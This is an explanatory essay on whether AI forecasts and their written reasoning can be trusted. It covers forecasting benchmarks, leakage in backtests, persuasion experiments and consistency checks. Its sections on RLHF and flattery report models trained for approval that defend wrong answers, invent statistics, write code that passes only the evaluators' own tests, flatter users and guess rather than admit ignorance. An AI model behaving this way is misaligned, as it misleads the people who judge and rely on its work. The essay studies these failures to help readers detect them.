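On 16 July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before producing a final forecast. Cassi also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard limited to dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

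The institute tested whether each leading system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is small enough to reject equal accuracy, but a test can also miss a real difference because it has too little data. The institute said that the 95% intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

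In *The Copier Line*, a post analyzing the institute's public data, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that Cassi beat the market price on market questions by 0.022 Brier points (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035). On the Brier Index for market questions, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6 in August.

### An old baseline and a visible price

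Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it complained that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline from July 2024. It also said that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone" and had hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.

The complaint that the human forecasters worked alone is overstated, since the experiment had a group stage. The complaint that their forecasts date from 2024 is stronger. Forecasts do not get worse with age, but people and AI systems have answered different questions, so comparing them relies on the difficulty correction. The institute says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable as time passes, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters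 Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that there are so many AI entries that one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market. ForecastBench prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a system could score well by repeating it. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts.

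Dominus calculated that submitting the market price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of the top entries, scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt, slightly worse than copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to every question.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests, some of which would look impressive by chance. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and they arguably need a less strict correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested by themselves, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

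The count of 442 is slightly unfair to the AI systems. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompt, so a system that copied the prompt's price would also have lost. Still, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying that price. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and their lead is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

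In a *Financial Times* test cited by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but according to its written reasoning, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct call is weak evidence that their judgment is better than the market's. The AI system's reliance on markets matters more for the managers, because no market quotes a price for what employment will be in 2036 if they release their product.

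### Professionals against bots

The Metaculus contests avoid the problem of the old baseline because people and machines answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus entered 173 AI systems, which it calls bots, in its spring 2026 contest of 297 questions. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots never saw the professionals' answers.

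Metaculus picked the ten best bots on the questions that the professionals had not answered, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability).

If the professionals said 0.70 and the bots 0.60, the bots score −15.4. Zero means a draw.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
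|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% lower. The bots showed no clear improvement through the first four contests, then nearly closed the gap in less than a year. In spring the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots had larger margins when they did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the difference between the two teams was still too small to tell which was better.

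Individual professionals have also lost ground to the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. When Good Judgment made its case in July, it said Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin. That was true of the results published by then, but it no longer is.

Most of the strongest entries are specialised systems that guide a general model through research and forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post, the blogger Scott Alexander put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these systems. Managers who simply ask the company's own model would be using a somewhat weaker forecaster than the contest winners.

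### How far ahead the tests reach

ForecastBench was designed to test long horizons. Forecasters make eight forecasts on each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. But Karger and colleagues could report results only up to 180 days. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts from July 2024 can be scored in July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts in July 2034.

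The July announcement concerned much shorter horizons than the benchmark's design suggests. The institute adds a system to the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. Cassi's entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, and it first overtook the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, 50 days later. If it started forecasting on 10 May, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts had come due by 16 July. The claim of parity is therefore good evidence about forecasts roughly a month ahead. The Metaculus questions from spring 2026 were also short-term, since they all resolved between January and May.

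The AI benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) breaks accuracy down by the time left before the event, but on a scale of hours, starting with forecasts made in the last three hours. Accuracy generally improved as the event approached and more information came in. Some models did better than the market at longer lead times, but the market did better near the end because it took in news faster. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for horizons of many years, because the models are too new to have a record of that length.

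A system can score well on short questions despite an error that becomes serious over a decade. Suppose the chance of a government banning the managers' product is 2% a year, and the system estimates 1%. On a one-year question, the error raises its expected Brier score by (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001. The interval around Cassi's lead over the market was about 350 times as wide, so no existing contest could detect the error. Over ten years, the true probability of a ban rises to 18.3%, while the system's estimate implies 9.6%. The error now raises the expected score by 0.0076, or 76 times as much, and the managers' figure is about half the true probability.

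AI systems readily answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog, asked two of them whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way. Alexander himself was reluctant to accept the same systems' estimates of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause his movement had invested in heavily. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems forecast well, and admitted that this looked bad.

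The managers' question is even harder because it is conditional. About a year before Alexander's November post, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the managers. Suppose they are more likely to release the product if rivals have already released similar ones, and the rivals' products put people out of work. Employment would then be more likely to fall in the futures where the managers release, even if their own decision had no effect on it. Alexander describes an experiment that uses Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to separate cause from coincidence. The researchers can reload a saved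 game, change one thing and see what happens. This will be a useful test of whether AI systems can tell the difference, though a game is much simpler than a labour market.

Employment in 2036 will also depend on how fast AI improves, which good forecasters have predicted badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. According to Alexander, the AI systems that forecast best made the same mistake as the best human forecasters. A strong record on elections and car deliveries may therefore not carry over to AI progress, the variable that matters most here.

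### What people have managed over longer periods

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters, who had a record of general forecasting skill, were about as accurate overall as the subject experts. This extends the comparison to roughly three years.

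*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored much longer-range forecasts, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. People had forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

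Given that last finding, the managers could check whether the model beats simple methods, such as assuming that the current trend continues, on employment questions one or two years ahead. If it does not, they have little reason to expect better for 2036. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the study deliberately chose things that rarely change. Most countries neither build a nuclear bomb nor lose territory over 25 years, so a forecaster can be right about most of them by predicting no change, but there is no such easy default for a new technology's effect on jobs.

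There is little other evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. Many of the forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple method to compare them with, so a correct forecast might just have been an easy one. It was also often unclear whether the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate.

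This finding reflects poor records and does not show that long-range forecasting is impossible. AI could help fix the records. A developer could have a model answer thousands of precise ten-year questions today and store the answers, but could not score them until 2036, when the model would be long obsolete.

### Testing on the past

Researchers can avoid the wait by testing a model on past events that its training text does not cover. They can let the model search articles published before the question's date, and they can score thousands of its forecasts in a day, provided that no information about the outcome reaches the model.

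*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made an early claim of parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. On two rounds of questions that had already resolved, its system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant. The developers found that leaked information affected 1.65% of search results. Their live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

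A small leak is enough to distort a comparison this close. Suppose that the system's honest score was the same as the superforecasters', 0.111, but it knew the answers to a share s of the questions and scored zero on them. Its average would be

(1 − s) × 0.111,

which equals 0.108 when s is about 0.027. Knowing fewer than 3 answers in 100 would account for the whole difference. The 1.65% refers to search results, and a system reads several of those for each question, so the share of questions affected could be higher.

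Leaks can come from a model's training or from its search results. Karger and colleagues note that a model's cutoff date is usually an estimate, and that later rounds of training may add newer facts. Search engines also get dates wrong, and a page first published before an event may have been edited after it. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that a language model had slightly outperformed the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Danny Halawi, one of the creators of ForecastBench, did not get the same result on other questions, and critics thought that wrongly dated articles might have revealed some answers.

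Telling a model to ignore outcomes in its training data does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models given this instruction and models whose training data did not include the outcomes.

The choice of questions can also leak the answers, especially over long horizons. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher looks for questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?" that already have an answer. Every answer must be yes, because a no could not be certain until 2040. A model with no forecasting skill could therefore get a perfect score by always answering yes.

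A developer could run a ten-year test by building a model with a 2016 cutoff, but would have to make sure that none of its training text had been updated since. The model would also have less to learn from than current systems do, so a poor result would be weak evidence about how well they forecast. Because the test would cover only one decade, the model's score would also depend heavily on a few large events. The pandemic of 2020 disrupted employment, travel, government debt and school results at once, so a model that failed to foresee it could lose points on hundreds of questions because of one mistake.

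## What experiments show about persuasive AI and accuracy

Forecasting contests score only the probability that a system submits. The managers would also get three pages of reasoning, which will largely determine whether they believe the number. This can mislead them, because the most convincing reasoning is not always the most accurate. In some experiments where people talked with chatbots or graded their answers, the chatbots became more persuasive while their accuracy stayed the same or fell.

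### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them to take one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. They used 707 issues and 19 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in early 2025.

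The average effect was 9.4 points. In a follow-up a month later, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

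| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model trained on persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
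| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model in the second row was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, and using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6.

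The last row of the table is the most relevant to an obedient adviser. The researchers did nothing to make the newer GPT-4o more persuasive. OpenAI had changed the model's training for its own reasons, and the new version was more persuasive and less accurate than the older one when people told it to persuade.

The models persuaded people mainly through the amount of information they gave. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the whole study. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 15.5 true claims per conversation, about three times the study average of 4.7, and 6.6 false ones, about seven times the average of 0.9.

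The false claims do not seem to be what made the AI persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. They found some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to produce 20 claims in nine minutes runs out of well-supported ones. A model can mislead people in this way even if it is not trying to deceive them.

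The managers would be asking for a forecast rather than for persuasion, so these figures probably overstate how much their model would mislead them. The study also measured the accuracy of individual claims but not of conclusions, because political opinions have no ground truth. The researchers doubted that many people outside an experiment would sit through long, dense political conversations with a chatbot. That doubt applies less to the managers, because reading three dense pages about employment is part of their job.

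*AI Out-Persuades Expert Humans in Text-Based Dialogue*, a study from June 2026, found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

### Training on what judges approve

The chatbots in the political study had been told to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would become misleading when its developers wanted only correct answers. The study used two small models of the time and two tasks with known correct answers.

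In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program. Ten students then had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

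The researchers trained each model with RLHF and had the evaluators judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers. For the programming task, they noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. Training changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal but barely changed how often the models were right.

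| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. They made an effort, using the full three minutes to read answers from both versions of the model and spending slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

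The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. One invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Before training, a model might argue for one answer and end up defending the other, which exposed the error. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

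Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

### A judge who had not read the story

Later work has weakened the reading result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The code also cut the passages given to the model under training so short that in about 87% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training,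 the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran it with a newer model, the full passages and a reward model that was given those passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming experiment had similar but milder faults, since the code cut short about a third of the problems.

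The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time cannot check a long article against every answer. The critics thought this was a poor model of how companies train chatbots, but the 2024 paper had presented its methods as standard practice. The reading experiments are now weak evidence about ordinary training.

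Anyone who grades a forecast about 2036, however, is in much the same position as a judge who has not read the story. An economist can check the model's claims about past employment but cannot look up the next ten years. Even so, an uninformed judge does not always make a model worse. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept their newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as it had in the original setup. The difference between 49% and 72% accuracy came largely from whether the reward model and the system it was training had access to the facts.

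Wen and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced the reward model with the true answers. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the arguments became less convincing because the training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators more often said they were unsure. A forecaster trained only on outcomes might also be accurate but fail to persuade the people who need to act on its forecasts.

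### When approval rewards the truth

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability r, and that judges approve right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability w. Its average approval is

rc + (1 − r)w = w + r(c − w).

How much approval a model gains by raising its accuracy, r, depends on c − w, the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If c and w are equal, greater accuracy does not increase approval, but the model can still gain approval by making its answers more convincing, which raises both c and w.

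Suppose a model is right half the time. Judges who can check its answers approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, while judges who cannot check approve 60% of answers, whether right or wrong. Training could make the model right 70% of the time, or it could improve the writing without changing accuracy. Suppose also that better writing raises approval of wrong answers from 30% to 40% among judges who can check, and approval of all answers from 60% to 70% among judges who cannot.

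| Result of training | Approval from judges who can check | Approval from judges who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% |
| Right 70% of the time | 72% | 60% |
| More convincing, still right half the time | 65% | 70% |

Judges who can check accuracy reward improvements in both accuracy and writing, but they reward accuracy more. When judges can't check, they reward only better writing, even though they may sincerely want the truth and nobody has asked the model to mislead.

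For forecasts, c − w is likely to be small, because people can barely tell from a written explanation whether a single forecast is accurate, as the tournament data from Karvetski and colleagues showed.

Hiring better judges would solve only part of the problem. If the developer paid labour economists to mark thousands of forecasts and trained the model on their marks, the economists would catch mistakes that the managers would miss. But they do not know what employment will be in 2036 either. When two forecasts were equally sound on everything they could check, they would prefer the more convincing one, so the training would select for whatever convinces economists. A second opinion would also become less useful, because an outside economist who read the three pages would be exactly the kind of reader the model had learned to satisfy.

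The developer could try to correct for this with questions whose answers it knows and the judges don't, such as forecasts that have already resolved. Whenever the judges approved a wrong answer to one of these, the model would lose points instead of gaining them. It would then do best to be convincing only when it was right. The method needs a large supply of such questions, and most of them would concern short horizons. The model might also learn to recognise them and go on pleasing the judges everywhere else. (Having a second system argue the other side is a different remedy, which tries to increase c − w by showing the judge more.)

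### Flattery and guessing

AI systems are sometimes trained on ratings from their users, who have their own reasons for liking an answer. Chandna and colleagues distinguish this from training on ratings from paid annotators. They doubt the 2024 experiments but accept that rewarding approval gives a system an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial products.

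Flattery may help a chatbot persuade people. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, analysed conversations in which an adviser tried to change somebody's answer to a factual question. Of the tactics they looked for, flattery was the most closely associated with success. This correlation does not prove that flattery changed anyone's mind, but it suggests that the managers should be wary of a forecast that opens by praising their launch plan.

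A system can also please its readers by answering when it should admit that it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, measures this with factual questions. It calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. In its autumn 2026 results, this share ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

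These rates cover only the questions a model did not know the answer to. A model that knew 90 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59% of the rest would give about six wrong answers and decline four times. The rates still vary strikingly among models that are all near the front of the field, which suggests that the way developers build such systems does not make guessing unavoidable.

A low guessing rate does not guarantee good forecasts. A forecaster never knows the answer, and can express doubt by giving a probability closer to 0.5 instead of declining. A model that guesses at facts it doesn't know might still give sensible probabilities, so the managers would have to test its forecasts separately. They can still use the guessing rate to help judge the three pages of reasoning, which will contain many statements of fact.

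### Where AI advice made people more accurate

The same ability to supply relevant information can correct false beliefs. In earlier experiments, people who believed in a conspiracy theory often revised their view after discussing it with an AI system. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines what causes this. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

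Information from AI can also make people's beliefs less accurate, as in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for rewards while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to persuade them argued for one of the answers. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether its answer was right or wrong. It raised the quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. The benefit of a persuasive adviser therefore depends on how often the adviser is right, which nobody has measured for ten-year forecasts.

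Only one of these experiments concerned forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people on 21 November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of commercial flights and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Some had help from GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model, but told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had a much weaker model that would not discuss forecasts.

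People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad assistant made errors 28% smaller, even though the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the assistants were asked directly how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, the good one's forecast was about 20% too high and the bad one's was about 471% too high.

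One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, explains much of this odd result. The correct figure is enormous, and many participants answered far too low, possibly because they confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant tended to give high figures, which happened to help here. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave the question out, so the comparison without it is weaker evidence than the comparison with it.

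Even after that correction, the bad assistant's users did better than the control group. Talking through a question with an AI that proposes numbers may help people who would otherwise be wildly wrong. The managers probably have less to gain than members of the public guessing at unfamiliar quantities. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much better the assistants were than no AI.

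The bad assistant may have made the group less accurate collectively, even though it helped individual members. With the Bitcoin question again excluded, its users scored 0.28 on a median-based measure of collective accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the control group (lower is better). One possible reason is that people working alone make errors in different directions, which partly cancel, while a shared biased adviser pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Including the Bitcoin question reversed the order, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Even so, a company whose managers all consult the same model should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

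### Advice without feedback

The participants in that experiment could find out within six weeks whether their assistant had been any good. The study by Jones and colleagues is the closest parallel to a forecast about 2036, because some of its participants never found out. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. It was right about all of the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others, and on the fifth it always disagreed with the student.

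When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they became less likely to agree with an adviser that had been wrong. On the fifth question, 95% of those with the reliable adviser ended up agreeing with it, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions. In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were nearly the same, at 90% and 89%.

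In those two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among students who got feedback, the adviser talked 67% out of the right answer if it had been reliable before and 21% if it had not. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

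People's own knowledge gave them some protection against false answers. In their first conversation, on a question they felt confident about, students in the first two experiments accepted 84% of the adviser's true answers and 57% of its false ones. On the questions they were least sure of, they were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones. The managers know their product well, so they would probably notice a false claim about what it does. They know much less that would help them judge the model's explanation of how the product will affect national employment.

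Even with feedback, the students with the unreliable adviser did not learn why it was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the adviser to argue for wrong answers. Managers who discovered a bad forecast from their model might also have trouble telling error from deception, and the two would need different remedies.

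These participants were psychology students answering puzzles. The managers have more at stake and more time, and they could ask for the model's record on past questions, which the students could not. These experiments covered political opinions, settled facts and, in one case, events five weeks ahead. None measured how AI advice affects people's beliefs about events years away. Researchers could start to measure this by giving randomly chosen people AI advice on questions that resolve in one, two and five years, and recording how much the advice changed their beliefs and whether it made them more accurate.

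## Checking a forecast without being convinced by it: consistency tests and debate

The managers in the accounts-software example cannot wait for the 2036 figures, and the experiments on persuasion give them little reason to trust their own reaction to the model's three pages. But they can find some errors today by asking the model many related questions and checking whether its answers could all be right, or by having a second AI system argue against the forecast in front of them.

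### Answers that cannot all be right

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. They found contradictions even in Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board, which should make no difference, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

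They also assembled 380 forecasting questions, most from an existing collection and some about dates as late as 2050, and tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 1,220 variants of them. GPT-4's answers seriously contradicted each other on 11% of pairs asking whether something would happen and whether it would not, and on 12.5% of sets of rewordings of the same question. On questions involving conditional probabilities, the figure was 59%, hardly better than GPT-3.5-turbo's 69%. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the serious contradictions between rewordings.

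The managers need conditional probabilities, so that last test matters most to them. Suppose they ask about a severe fall in employment, of five percentage points or more by 2036. In separate sessions, so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another, it gives a 0.5 probability that the company releases the product, a 0.3 probability of a severe fall if it does, and 0.1 if it does not. Together these imply

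P(severe fall) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

If the model is asked for the overall probability in a fourth session and answers 0.1, its answers contradict one another. The overall probability could be 0.1 only if the release were certain not to happen or made no difference.

### What a contradiction costs

Some contradictions are worse than others, and a model that says 48% one day and 50% the next is not useless. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how bad a contradiction is by the profit that a bettor could make from it whatever happens. Imagine that the model has to buy and sell bets at prices matching its probabilities. A bettor could make four bets against it:

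- buy, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a severe fall;
- sell, for $30, the same ticket with a refund if the company does not release;
- sell, for $10, the same ticket with a refund if the company does release;
- sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if the company releases.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, severe fall | +$90 | −$70 | $0 | −$10 | $10 |
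| Release, no severe fall | −$10 | +$30 | $0 | −$10 | $10 |
| No release, severe fall | +$90 | $0 | −$90 | +$10 | $10 |
| No release, no severe fall | −$10 | $0 | +$10 | +$10 | $10 |

The bettor makes $10 in every case without knowing anything about employment. At fixed prices she could repeat the bets forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume that each bet moves the price against her, which limits the profit. For an overall probability a and the probability b implied by the other answers, the guaranteed profit in this example is

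−2 ln( √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives 0.020. Paleka and colleagues fail any set of answers that scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for giving two rival parties a 50% and a 60% chance of winning the same election. The formula gives higher scores to errors near 0 and 1. Giving the parties 89% and 1% also misses a total of 100% by ten points, but scores more than five times as high.

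### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran ten such checks on eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They compared the violations with the models' Brier scores on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. The check that best predicted those scores tests whether the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Violations of this check correlated with inaccuracy at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles.

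The check in the managers' example did much worse, at 0.20 and −0.11. A different way of measuring the same violations gave 0.77 and 0.06, so the size of the relationship is unclear. All ten checks together, priced as bets, correlated with inaccuracy at 0.62 and 0.49, only a little better than the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the relationship may exist because more capable models do better on tests in general.

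Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then moves its answers to the prices the bettor would choose. (In the managers' example, the overall figure would move from 0.1 to about 0.14.) The forecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Training for accuracy, however, does seem to help consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which a model rewarded for forecasting real events contradicted itself less, although it had not been trained to be consistent.

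Easy checks have also become much less useful. By late 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models correctly handled simple relations between events, such as when two events can't both happen, so the managers would need to use harder checks.

These correlations come from questions that resolved within months. To cover a longer horizon, Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether the models that contradicted themselves least were also the most accurate several years ahead.

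### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one in the managers' example, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but fails the check that best predicted accuracy, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. No set of consistency checks can rule out mistakes that are consistent with each other. A model could answer a thousand questions about 2036 without contradicting itself even if its answers all rested on the mistaken assumption that new software always creates as many jobs as it destroys.

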